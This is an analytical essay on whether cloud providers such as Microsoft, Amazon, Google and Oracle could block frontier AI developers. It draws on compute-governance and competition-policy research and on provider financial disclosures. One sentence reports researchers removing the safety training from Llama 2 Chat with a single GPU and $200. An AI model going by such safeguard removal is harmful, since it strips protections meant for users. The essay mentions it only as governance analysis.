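# Whether cloud computing providers can block frontier AI development

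## How frontier developers get computing power, and what it would mean to block it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the best available capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. They all need enormous amounts of computing power, but some of them own almost none of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that operate computers and rent them to other firms. A cloud provider could in principle stop renting to a developer. Whether providers could stop or slow a frontier developer this way, alone or together, matters to anyone trying to work out who has power over the course of AI, such as a government writing rules or a campaign group deciding whom to pressure.

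### Chips, data centres and rental

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model consists of. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for rendering images). Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Developers use these chips to run experiments, train new models, and run finished models to answer users' requests, which the industry calls inference. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and inference. So a developer that lost a provider would probably lose both some of its research and some of the business that pays for it.

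According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training the model Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations. One Nvidia H100, the industry's standard chip for comparison, can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at low precision, so a single H100 would need about 8,000 years. The developer, xAI, used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which would take about a month at that speed and longer in practice, since chips never reach their theoretical maximum. The computing power used for frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s.

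The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips. An AI data centre is a set of buildings full of such racks, with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Ordinary data centres don't have enough of either, so a developer that loses its AI data centres can't simply move into one.

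When a developer rents this capacity, it gets remote access to the chips, often under a contract of several years. The provider can refuse service because it keeps the building, the power supply and the network connection. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it. The provider could unplug the chip, but in practice it would close the customer's access over the network. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can't be recalled once a copy is out. A developer that a provider locks out still has its staff, its methods and any copies of its models stored elsewhere, but it needs somewhere to run the models.

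### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Fleets mix several kinds of AI chip, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. H100-equivalents instead express a fleet's computing power as the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, the speed of the links between chips, or whether a developer's software runs on them, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may be far from interchangeable.

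The other unit is the gigawatt, a billion watts of electrical power. Companies often disclose a data centre's power when they would not disclose its chips, but they measure that power in different ways. Technology companies usually quote IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to that, while the chips' own rated power is only about half of total facility power. All of these figures measure capacity, and actual consumption is typically lower.

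How much computing a gigawatt can power depends on the chips. The figures below follow from the specifications Epoch AI uses in its models. Some of those specifications, especially for Trainium2, are estimates.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | IT power per chip, with its share of the server and network | H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 watts | about 690,000 |
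| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 watts | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 watts | about 1,210,000 |

As a rule of thumb, a gigawatt of IT power supported somewhat under a million H100-equivalents in the fleets of late 2025, and it supports more as newer chips come in. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. It disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026, compared with the roughly 0.8 gigawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

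### The supply chain in outline

Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits in the same package as the processor. Server makers assemble the chips into racks. Someone must build a data center and secure electricity for it, from the grid or from gas turbines on the site. A cloud provider then installs the racks and rents the computing power to the developer.

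The largest data-centre owners are called hyperscalers. The term covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, are newer, smaller providers that rent out mainly AI chips. Roles in the industry overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and trains models. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so the company a developer rents from may itself be renting that capacity.

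A refusal can also start with the cloud providers' suppliers. Nvidia, for example, affects how much computing power OpenAI can rent by choosing which clouds get chips first. Cloud providers compete for the same chips and electricity that a developer would need if it built its own data centers. Some of cloud providers' apparent power over developers may therefore belong to the companies that supply those chips and electricity.

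### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Both companies are reportedly interested in owning chips, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, but for now outside companies control most of the computing power they use.

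Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own their computing hardware. No outside cloud provider can cut off DeepMind, which competes for capacity within Google against search, advertising and paying customers. Google's finance chief has described the company's machine-learning capacity as split about evenly between the cloud business and everything else. Google's management could cut DeepMind's share at any time, but that power is internal to the company and doesn't come from the cloud market. Meta is slightly more exposed to outside providers because, although it owns most of the computing power it uses, it has signed large rental deals with Google, CoreWeave and others since 2025.

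SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), owns data centres and also rents them to competitors. Its prospectus, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at the Colossus II site while Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the first Colossus. Google also rents chips to Anthropic while training rival models. If either company refused to supply a competitor, it would lose rental income but might help its own AI business.

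Even if every cloud provider refused to serve frontier developers, frontier AI development as a whole would not stop. The refusal would affect OpenAI and Anthropic but leave DeepMind almost untouched.

A provider can also harm a developer without evicting it, by declining to supply more capacity. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a developer growing at that rate got no new capacity for a year, it would end the year with about a third of the capacity it had planned on.

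### Chokepoints and veto points

Political scientists have long studied this kind of power. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states can coerce others through economic networks that nobody built for that purpose. Markets often route exchange through a few hubs, because each newcomer gains by joining the network that others already use. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, began in the 1970s as a replacement for telegrams and telex, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions. A state with authority over such a hub can watch the traffic or cut somebody off. Farrell and Newman call cutting somebody off the chokepoint effect.

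They add that the state needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States had these for finance and could push foreign banks out of the system. It had nothing comparable for ordering its internet companies to cut others off, although much of the internet's traffic ran through American hubs.

For computing power, a chokepoint is a stage of supply that has few suppliers and no timely substitute, and where suppliers can exclude a chosen customer. Cloud providers can clearly exclude customers, but whether they meet the other two conditions is disputed. The comparison with SWIFT is also imperfect, since a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a developer has little reason to care which cloud its rivals use. Farrell and Newman themselves doubt that their account covers commodities with many sellers and no shared network. Their example is oil, whose market is diverse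 enough to have "no single point of control." Much of the disagreement about cloud providers is over whether renting AI chips is more like using SWIFT or buying oil.

A veto point is a place where one actor's refusal is enough to stop a project. The idea comes from the study of legislatures. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept.

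A developer needs only enough willing cloud providers to meet its computing needs, so providers can't be counted like veto players, who must all approve a bill. Suppose five providers of equal size each have a 30% chance of refusing a certain developer, independently of one another. If the developer needed all five, the chance of it being blocked would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it needed only one, all five would have to refuse, and the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A large developer is probably somewhere in between, because one provider may not have enough capacity for it. If it needed any three of the five, the chance would be about 16%.

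Adding providers therefore makes blocking easier in the legislative case and harder in the market case. The market calculation multiplies the separate probabilities that each provider refuses, which works only if providers decide independently. A government order, or a scandal that frightened every provider, could produce a joint refusal, in which several providers deny service to the same developer at the same time. The small product of the separate probabilities would then not be a useful estimate of the chance of a block.

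### Scarcity is a different thing from a veto

A binding constraint is the input that limits output, so a little more of it would raise output at once. If a data centre has 100,000 chips but only enough electricity to run 60,000, electricity is the binding constraint, and another 10,000 chips would go unused.

Scarcity alone doesn't give the seller of an input the power to block a buyer, though people often assume it does. In a 2023 interview with the economics magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT, Farrell considered what would happen if Australia refused to sell coal to China. Chinese businesses would be angry about having to pay more, but they would find coal elsewhere on the world market. Even if coal were very scarce and expensive, no single seller could block them. Similarly, if twenty providers have AI chips and all are nearly full, a developer that one provider turns away can bid for space at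 the other nineteen.

In the reverse case, an input is plentiful but has only one seller. For example, a utility with power to spare could own the only line into a data centre. A little more electricity would not increase the data centre's output, but the utility could shut it down by cutting the supply. Farrell's own example is the clearing system for dollar payments. A global bank that loses access to it can no longer operate as one, however many dollars there are in the world.

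An actor has leverage over a developer when it can change what the developer does by supplying, withholding or threatening to withhold something the developer needs. A veto is the most extreme form of leverage. A provider with less leverage might still charge a higher price, impose conditions on use or cause a delay. How far it can go depends on how much a refusal would harm each side, and a threat to refuse has little force if refusing would ruin the provider first.

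Chip scarcity affects a provider's leverage by changing the replacement time, which is how long a developer needs to restore lost capacity from other sources. If other providers have idle chips, a developer that loses one supplier can move as fast as its engineers can manage. If every chip is under contract for years, it has to outbid someone or wait for new data centers, and even a provider with many competitors may have something close to a veto in the meantime. The developer would lose money and some customers if the gap lasted a few weeks, but over a year, with its rivals still growing, it could lose its place at the frontier.

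## The case that cloud providers are a chokepoint

Two groups of researchers have described cloud providers as a chokepoint, for nearly opposite reasons. AI safety researchers wanted a way to enforce rules on developers and thought cloud providers could help, while competition policy researchers thought the providers already had too much power over developers. The main statements of both arguments date from 2023 and 2024, when AI chips were very hard to get and Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

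### Which properties of computing power survive renting

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, such as data, algorithms and skilled people. Their reasons are that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few companies supply it. They are writing about AI chips in general, and some of these properties hold better than others for chips that a developer rents.

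The data centres used for frontier training can cover several football fields, so anyone with satellite images can probably find most of them. But the images don't show who is renting the chips or what the chips are used for. The cloud provider knows who is renting them and can work out part of what they are used for, which is why Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring providers to report their largest users to a regulator.

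Access to rented chips is easy to restrict because the provider can cut off a customer. Governments have had much less success restricting access to algorithms. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is also easy to measure, unlike the talent of a research team. Chips have known specifications, and providers often bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so they already have a record of how much each customer could have computed.

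The claim that there are few suppliers is the weakest one for the cloud. Sastry and colleagues' most striking examples, TSMC and ASML, are further up the supply chain. For the cloud, they can say only that "a few large providers" dominate, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a customer refused by one of these could still try the other two.

The case that cloud providers are a chokepoint depends mostly on how few of them there are. A provider with one per cent of the market could detect, measure and exclude customers as well as a large one could, but an excluded customer would move to another provider.

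### What a provider could do for a regulator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest proposal for using cloud providers this way. It models their role on that of banks, which governments already require to check who their customers are, keep records and block illicit transfers. Governments also make airlines check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. The paper proposes similar duties for cloud providers, applied to the small number of customers who use enough computing power to build frontier AI.

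Cloud providers are useful to a regulator mainly because they have their own evidence about what a developer is doing. Without it, the regulator would have to rely on what the developer reports about itself. Working through providers also means the regulator doesn't have to approach every AI lab, though this saves little effort at the frontier, where there are only a handful of developers. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time.

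Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects a developer's models and data from theft. It guards the building, runs firewalls, updates firmware and keeps different customers' jobs apart. The developer stays responsible for its own staff, access rules and code, which the provider doesn't oversee. Heim and colleagues think this division of labour can stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Security adds to the provider's leverage mainly by narrowing the developer's options, because a company worried about theft can't take its most valuable models to just anyone with chips.

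As a record keeper, the provider stores information that it mostly already has, such as who the customer is, which chips the customer ordered and how long the customer used them. It can do this without looking at the customer's code or data. After an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained or deployed the system.

Verification takes more work because the provider has to check whether a customer's claims about itself and its computing are true. The table lists what Heim and colleagues found providers could use for these checks, based on interviews, privacy policies and other public information.

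| Kind of data | Examples | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Chips ordered, hours of use | The most the customer could have computed | Hardly, or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
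| Single server | How busy the processors and memory are | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | What the model is and how the customer made it | The provider normally can't look |

A cloud provider can use billing data alone to narrow down which customers could be training a frontier model. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a large job might achieve 34% of that. At that rate, the chips would perform about 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days (7.8 million seconds). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that number as its threshold for reporting a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take more chips, around 60,000, but very few customers rent even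 40,000.

The provider can look at the pattern of activity to tell training from inference. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The servers exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Inference involves constant internet traffic because users send questions and get answers. One group of researchers trained a classifier on data from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and it identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

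A provider knows that OpenAI trains AI models without using a classifier, so these methods would matter more for a customer that was trying to hide, for example by splitting a training run among several providers so that each saw only a harmless-looking part. Heim and colleagues think this would be very hard at the frontier. If regulators set the threshold just above the computing power used for the largest existing model, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below the threshold. It would be difficult to find that many with large enough clusters, and spreading out the training run would make it less efficient.

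That is a good argument against secret training, but it doesn't apply to a developer that has lost a provider. Such a developer might need only one replacement, whereas hiding a training run takes more than ten providers at once.

Without reading a customer's code and data, a provider can't verify what kind of model the customer is building, whether it ran a required safety test, or whether it trained on forbidden data. Providers promise not to look at this material except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help. It uses a sealed-off part of a processor to certify a chosen fact about a job without revealing the rest. Nvidia's H100 already has such a part, but in early 2024 nobody had fully tested confidential computing for this purpose in commercial use.

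Finally, providers can act as enforcers, whether of a law or of their own terms of service. They already routinely close customers' accounts. Heim and colleagues also describe milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access, reducing its number of chips, stopping one job, or holding back capacity until the developer proves it has a government's approval. But a provider couldn't reliably block one model while leaving the customer's others alone, because it can't see which model is running. If it objected to a single Anthropic model, it would need Anthropic's cooperation or would have to act against the whole account.

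### How much of this amounts to a veto

Heim and colleagues claim only that a provider, by denying access, can prevent a customer from developing or deploying certain AI systems "with that provider." Nothing in the four roles stops the customer from going to another provider the next day. That's why they spend so much of the paper on international coordination. Developers use the chips remotely, so if one country imposed strict rules, they could rent in another.

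They propose a club of countries that would enforce the same rules and get access to advanced chips in return. The United States and its allies would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. This might work, but governments and the chip supply chain would make the policy effective, while cloud providers would only carry it out.

Both groups of authors would also prefer that providers not decide alone. Sastry and colleagues say that cloud companies face "flawed incentives", because a company that earns money from renting chips will tend to approve too many customers. They would have regulators make the decisions and providers carry them out. They also observed in 2024 that providers didn't seem to be using their power for political or ideological ends, but acknowledged that this might change.

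A cloud provider has more reason to help a developer cover up a violation when the two are the same company or close partners, because it profits from the developer's progress. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. These measures would give a regulator some control even over a company like Google, which no outside cloud provider can cut off.

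Heim and colleagues describe their proposal as a conceptual model that isn't ready to implement. They leave most questions of international law to others, and note that in early 2024 the US government had no explicit authority to make providers halt a domestic developer's training run.

Technical change could weaken the argument too. Reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year, and running a finished model takes far less than training it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, which no cloud provider could reliably prevent. But a company trying to stay at the frontier still needs very large amounts of computing power, so models that need little of it do little to reduce OpenAI's or Anthropic's dependence on their providers. Better methods for training one model across many smaller data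 centres would reduce that dependence more, because the companies could then use providers that are too small for them now.

### Steering a developer through the terms of the deal

The competition argument begins with a shortage of chips. The AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, describes a market in which even Microsoft was reportedly rationing its chips. A cloud provider in such a market has some choice about who gets chips first and at what price. The largest providers also invest in AI developers and sell their own AI models. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, argues that this gives them both the means and the motive to favour their own products and partners.

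Corrigan (2025) made the argument again two years later in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. He writes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and lists computing resources as the first of four chokepoints in the AI industry. The others are data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers.

Corrigan's main example is OpenAI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released for free in November 2022, was very popular and by some estimates cost $700,000 a day to run. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. It would also receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped the investment, and 49% after that. Corrigan thinks Microsoft probably couldn't have won such terms without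 its cloud business. That is plausible, although an investor with no data centres would also have won substantial concessions for $10 billion.

When a cloud provider gives a partner cheap computing power, developers without such a deal have to compete with that partner while paying full price, and their investors may push them to find a cloud partner too. Corrigan adds that a cloud provider could use what it learns from its customers to copy their products, but his example comes from Amazon's retail site.

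Leaving a cloud provider can be expensive. Clouds differ technically, so a developer that moves has to adapt its software and retrain its staff. Some providers charge "egress fees" for taking data out, or use contracts that make it hard to leave. Even if the developer finds all the chips it needs elsewhere, it may lose some of its customers on the old cloud, because large businesses tend to buy AI tools that work inside the cloud they already use.

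Corrigan says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about two-thirds of the cloud market. But that figure covers all cloud services, including storage and ordinary business software, so it may be a poor guide to who has AI chips to rent. He also recognises that some developers depend less on cloud providers, either because their models are small and need less computing power or because they are rich enough to build their own data centres, as Meta did when it spent about $27 billion on them in 2024.

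Some of the evidence in these two works weakens the case that cloud providers are a chokepoint. According to the AI Now Institute, some start-ups chose Oracle because it didn't compete with them. Nvidia didn't want the big cloud providers to become too powerful, so it gave CoreWeave and Lambda preferential access to its H100 chips. Microsoft then rented from CoreWeave. Corrigan concedes that the rise of CoreWeave and the recovery of Oracle's cloud business suggest that the market may be easier to enter than some experts had thought. OpenAI now rents from CoreWeave and Oracle as well as Microsoft, so the exclusivity in Corrigan's main example has ended.

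Corrigan also uses "chokepoint" to mean bargaining power, which is weaker than the power to cut a customer off. In most of his examples, the developer keeps its access to computing power but gives up money, shares, technology or independence in return. Microsoft had little reason to stop OpenAI when it stood to receive most of OpenAI's profits. The competition argument is therefore fairly good evidence that providers can bargain hard with developers, but much weaker evidence that they could or would shut one down.

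### Whether to use the chokepoint or loosen it

The safety researchers want governments to use the providers' position, while the competition researchers want to weaken it. The AI Now Institute suggests separating cloud businesses from AI development, so that no provider competes with its own customers. It also suggests requiring providers to serve everyone on equal terms, as common carriers such as railways must. Corrigan discusses banning egress fees, requiring clouds to work with one another, and setting up a government-run cloud as an alternative to private ones.

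These measures would make it harder for a provider to block a developer on its own initiative. If clouds were interoperable, a developer that lost its provider could move to another faster. A duty to serve all customers equally might bar a provider from refusing a developer because it disapproved of the developer's safety record, though the duty could still allow refusals required by law. The two programmes therefore conflict most over private refusals. A government could, in principle, make clouds compete harder for customers while requiring all of them to refuse the same developer.

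The two sides nearly agree on partnerships. Heim and colleagues want providers to be independent enough of their customers to inspect them honestly, and they suggest using antitrust law against the closest partnerships. They also admit that their proposal could make the market more concentrated. Compliance costs burden small companies most, and if those costs kept smaller providers out, developers would depend even more on the hyperscalers.

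## The case that cloud providers hold no veto

People who doubt that cloud providers could block a frontier developer give four reasons: a developer that one provider refuses can rent from another; chip makers and governments hold the real power; providers need their largest customers too much to turn them away; and developers may soon be able to train models without renting one huge block of chips. A campaign group's choice of target depends on which of these reasons hold. It should press chip makers and governments if they hold the power, but it may have no useful target if developers can always find another supplier.

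### A refused developer can rent elsewhere

*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) argues that AI developers have many ways to get computing power. The paper is about competition, not blocking developers, but a developer refused by one provider would need a competitive market. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and both benefit if regulators find the market competitive.

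Meyers and Bourreau list five ways for a developer to get computing power. It can buy its own chips, rent from a general cloud provider such as Amazon or Oracle, or rent from a specialist such as CoreWeave or Nebius. It can also use a colocation site, which is a data centre that several companies share, or apply for time on a publicly funded supercomputer. Developers often use several cloud providers, and those that use only one don't always choose one of the largest. Meyers and Bourreau also found little evidence that the big cloud providers had unduly constrained the developers they invest in, though they warn that this could change.

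They acknowledge that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 75% of the public cloud market and win almost all new AI projects in it, which they call a potential concern. But they think market shares are a poor guide when a market is growing and changing this fast, so they also look at investment and at which providers are gaining ground. Microsoft and Google were doing well in AI projects despite being smaller than Amazon overall, and cloud providers were investing about $250 billion in AI in 2025.

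This is decent evidence that the big clouds compete with one another. If Amazon dropped a developer, Google would have a reason to take it on. For a frontier developer, though, not all five options are practical. Meyers and Bourreau say that only a few developers, such as Meta and Samsung, seem to have the scale to supply themselves. Public supercomputers usually offer time for a limited period, which can help with training but not with serving users. A frontier developer would therefore mostly have to rely on other commercial providers, and few of those are large enough.

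The investment figures also support both sides. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in 2026 at more than $700 billion. The companies are racing each other, but joining them would be very expensive for a newcomer. Epoch AI estimates that five companies control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up slightly from about 60% at the start of 2024, so the rise of the neoclouds hasn't made ownership less concentrated.

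Anthropic's contracts are better evidence for this argument. According to the prospectus for its share sale, which Herrera describes, Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to suppliers including Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's part is $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033 under a take-or-pay contract, which means Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about 12% of the total, though Microsoft's share of Anthropic's computing power at any one time could differ because the contracts may cover different periods. Still, Anthropic could probably survive losing Microsoft. OpenAI has also gone from one main supplier to several.

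Having several suppliers helps a developer even when none of them has much to spare. Suppose a developer rents two gigawatts, split equally among four providers, and one of them refuses further service. If each of the other three can add only 50 megawatts, the developer has 1.65 gigawatts, or 83% of what it had before. If it had rented everything from the provider that refused, the same 150 megawatts from the other three would leave it with less than 8%.

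So the argument holds only if the developer has already spread its computing widely or the remaining providers have a lot of suitable capacity free. Those providers must not refuse the developer too.

### The power belongs to chip makers and governments

Even the researchers who want to regulate AI through the cloud give this argument some support. Their clearest examples of concentrated supply are TSMC and ASML, and their plan for international rules depends on governments restricting chip exports.

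Microsoft's preferences make little difference in the long run when Nvidia or the US government opposes them. If Microsoft refused to serve a developer that Nvidia wanted to help, Nvidia could favour CoreWeave when allocating its next chips, as it did in 2023, and CoreWeave could rent them to the developer. If Microsoft wanted to serve the developer but the US government had lawfully forbidden it, Microsoft would have to stop.

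This argument holds only if chip makers can get around a provider that refuses. They may not be able to if the provider owns another scarce resource, such as sites with a large electricity supply. Nvidia could send its chips to another company, but they would sit unused without that resource. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so Nvidia has less influence over them, although they still depend on other companies to manufacture those chips.

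The argument is weaker on speed. A cloud provider can close an account the same day, while TSMC can stop making chips but can't switch off those already running in Indiana. A developer that lost access to new chips would keep its existing capacity and feel the loss when it tried to grow, which would be soon for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

Chip manufacturers would also find it hard to single out one developer. TSMC mostly sells to companies that design chips, and those companies sell many of the chips to clouds. To stop Anthropic, TSMC would have to persuade Nvidia, Google and Amazon to impose the same condition on everyone who might rent to Anthropic. Even then, a cloud provider would have to be the one to refuse the customer. Chip manufacturers can therefore slow the whole industry much more easily than they can exclude one company.

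A government doesn't have this problem, because it can give orders to cloud providers directly. When it does, the government has made the decision, and the provider shouldn't be counted as a second, independent veto. But the government still needs someone to carry out the order, and the provider's records and control over access make that practical. Cloud providers may therefore lack a veto of their own but still be important to a government's.

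### Providers can't afford to lose their largest customers

A cloud provider has to pay for much of a data centre before its customer pays for using it. If the provider then refuses that customer, it loses the income but still has to pay for the data centre. As of June 2026, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329 billion, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. Some run for 20 years. Its contracts with customers are much shorter. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that their weighted average duration was 2.3 years.

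Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 70% of its AI sales. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so cutting OpenAI off would hurt it as both a supplier and an investor.

The best measure of the future business at stake is the contracted backlog, which is revenue that customers have signed up for but the provider hasn't yet earned. Companies report it as "remaining performance obligations". Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, from October 2026, include a commercial backlog of $677 billion but don't give OpenAI's share.

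Earlier figures imply a minimum for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* gives a total backlog of $368 billion for June 2025. A year later the total was $678 billion, and Microsoft said that the backlog excluding OpenAI had grown by 25%. Even if none of the $368 billion was OpenAI's, other customers' backlog could have grown to only $460 billion, so at least $218 billion, or 32% of the total, must have been OpenAI's in June 2026. Its share was probably higher, since OpenAI was already a large customer in 2025. If it accounted for $50 billion of the backlog then, its share in 2026 would be 41%.

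Oracle's figures are less clear. Oracle reported a backlog of $638 billion at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, up 363%, which implies about $138 billion a year earlier. Most of the increase came in a single quarter of 2025, when the total reached $455 billion. GuruFocus reported that a $300 billion deal with OpenAI added $317 billion to the backlog, but that is the entire increase for the quarter and probably includes other customers' contracts. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* attributes the jump to more than one large language model provider. If the deal was worth $300 billion and Oracle has delivered little of it, OpenAI makes up a little under half of Oracle's backlog.

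| | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at the end of fiscal year 2026 | $678 billion | $638 billion |
| OpenAI's share | At least 32% | Perhaps a little under half |
| Backlog compared with a year's revenue | 2 times revenue in fiscal 2026 | 7 times the minimum Oracle expects in fiscal 2027 |
| Free cash flow | $19.6 billion in the last quarter | Minus $23.7 billion over the year |

Oracle is in a much worse position to refuse OpenAI than Microsoft is. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle spent $28.45 billion on capital projects in the following quarter and sold $20 billion of shares. Customers prepaid about $10.5 billion of the spending, so they carry some of the risk. But Oracle would still have to explain to its lenders and shareholders why it was turning away a customer it had built so much capacity for.

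Losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft, but Microsoft could absorb the loss. OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue for the year, or about 7%, and nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers that don't build frontier models. The dependence may be growing. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion between July and September 2026, which would be 11% of Microsoft's revenue for that quarter. Microsoft made a profit of $36.6 billion in the same quarter.

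Microsoft has also turned down AI business before. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that he didn't want all the demand to be for a single service, and that when the company says no to some business, "the day after, I feel better." But Nadella was talking about declining new contracts, which is much easier than cutting off an existing customer.

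Whether a provider can afford to refuse a developer depends largely on who else would rent the chips. In a shortage, other developers would quickly take over much of the capacity, so the provider might lose little, while the refused developer would struggle to find a replacement. In a glut, the developer could move easily and the provider would be left with empty data centres. The claims that developers can rent elsewhere and that providers can't afford to refuse them are therefore both strongest in a glut, and a shortage weakens both. Herrera describes Microsoft as straining to bring enough capacity online, which looks more like a shortage. But very few companies could take over contracts as large as OpenAI's. The most likely are other frontier developers and the provider itself, if it trains its own models.

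This argument only concerns whether a provider would choose to refuse service, and a law may still require a provider to refuse. The provider and the developer also depend on each other. If the provider cut off service, the developer would lose computing power immediately, while most of the provider's losses would come over several years, so a provider with plenty of cash might outlast a developer with none.

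### Developers may stop needing one large block of chips

Most of the concern about cloud providers assumes that a frontier developer needs a large number of chips in one place. If the developer could use smaller groups of chips in many places, it could rent from providers that are too small for it today.

The difficulty is communication. Each group of chips uses different data to calculate adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The groups then have to combine their adjustments. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments takes up two terabytes. A long-distance link that carries a terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send it. If the calculation takes 10 seconds and the chips sit idle during each transfer, they are idle more than 60% of the time.

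One solution is to let each site train by itself and combine the results less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the same link would be busy for 16 seconds in every 1,000 or so, and the waiting would almost disappear. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so combining them may give a worse model for the same amount of computing. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual and found no loss of quality, but their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

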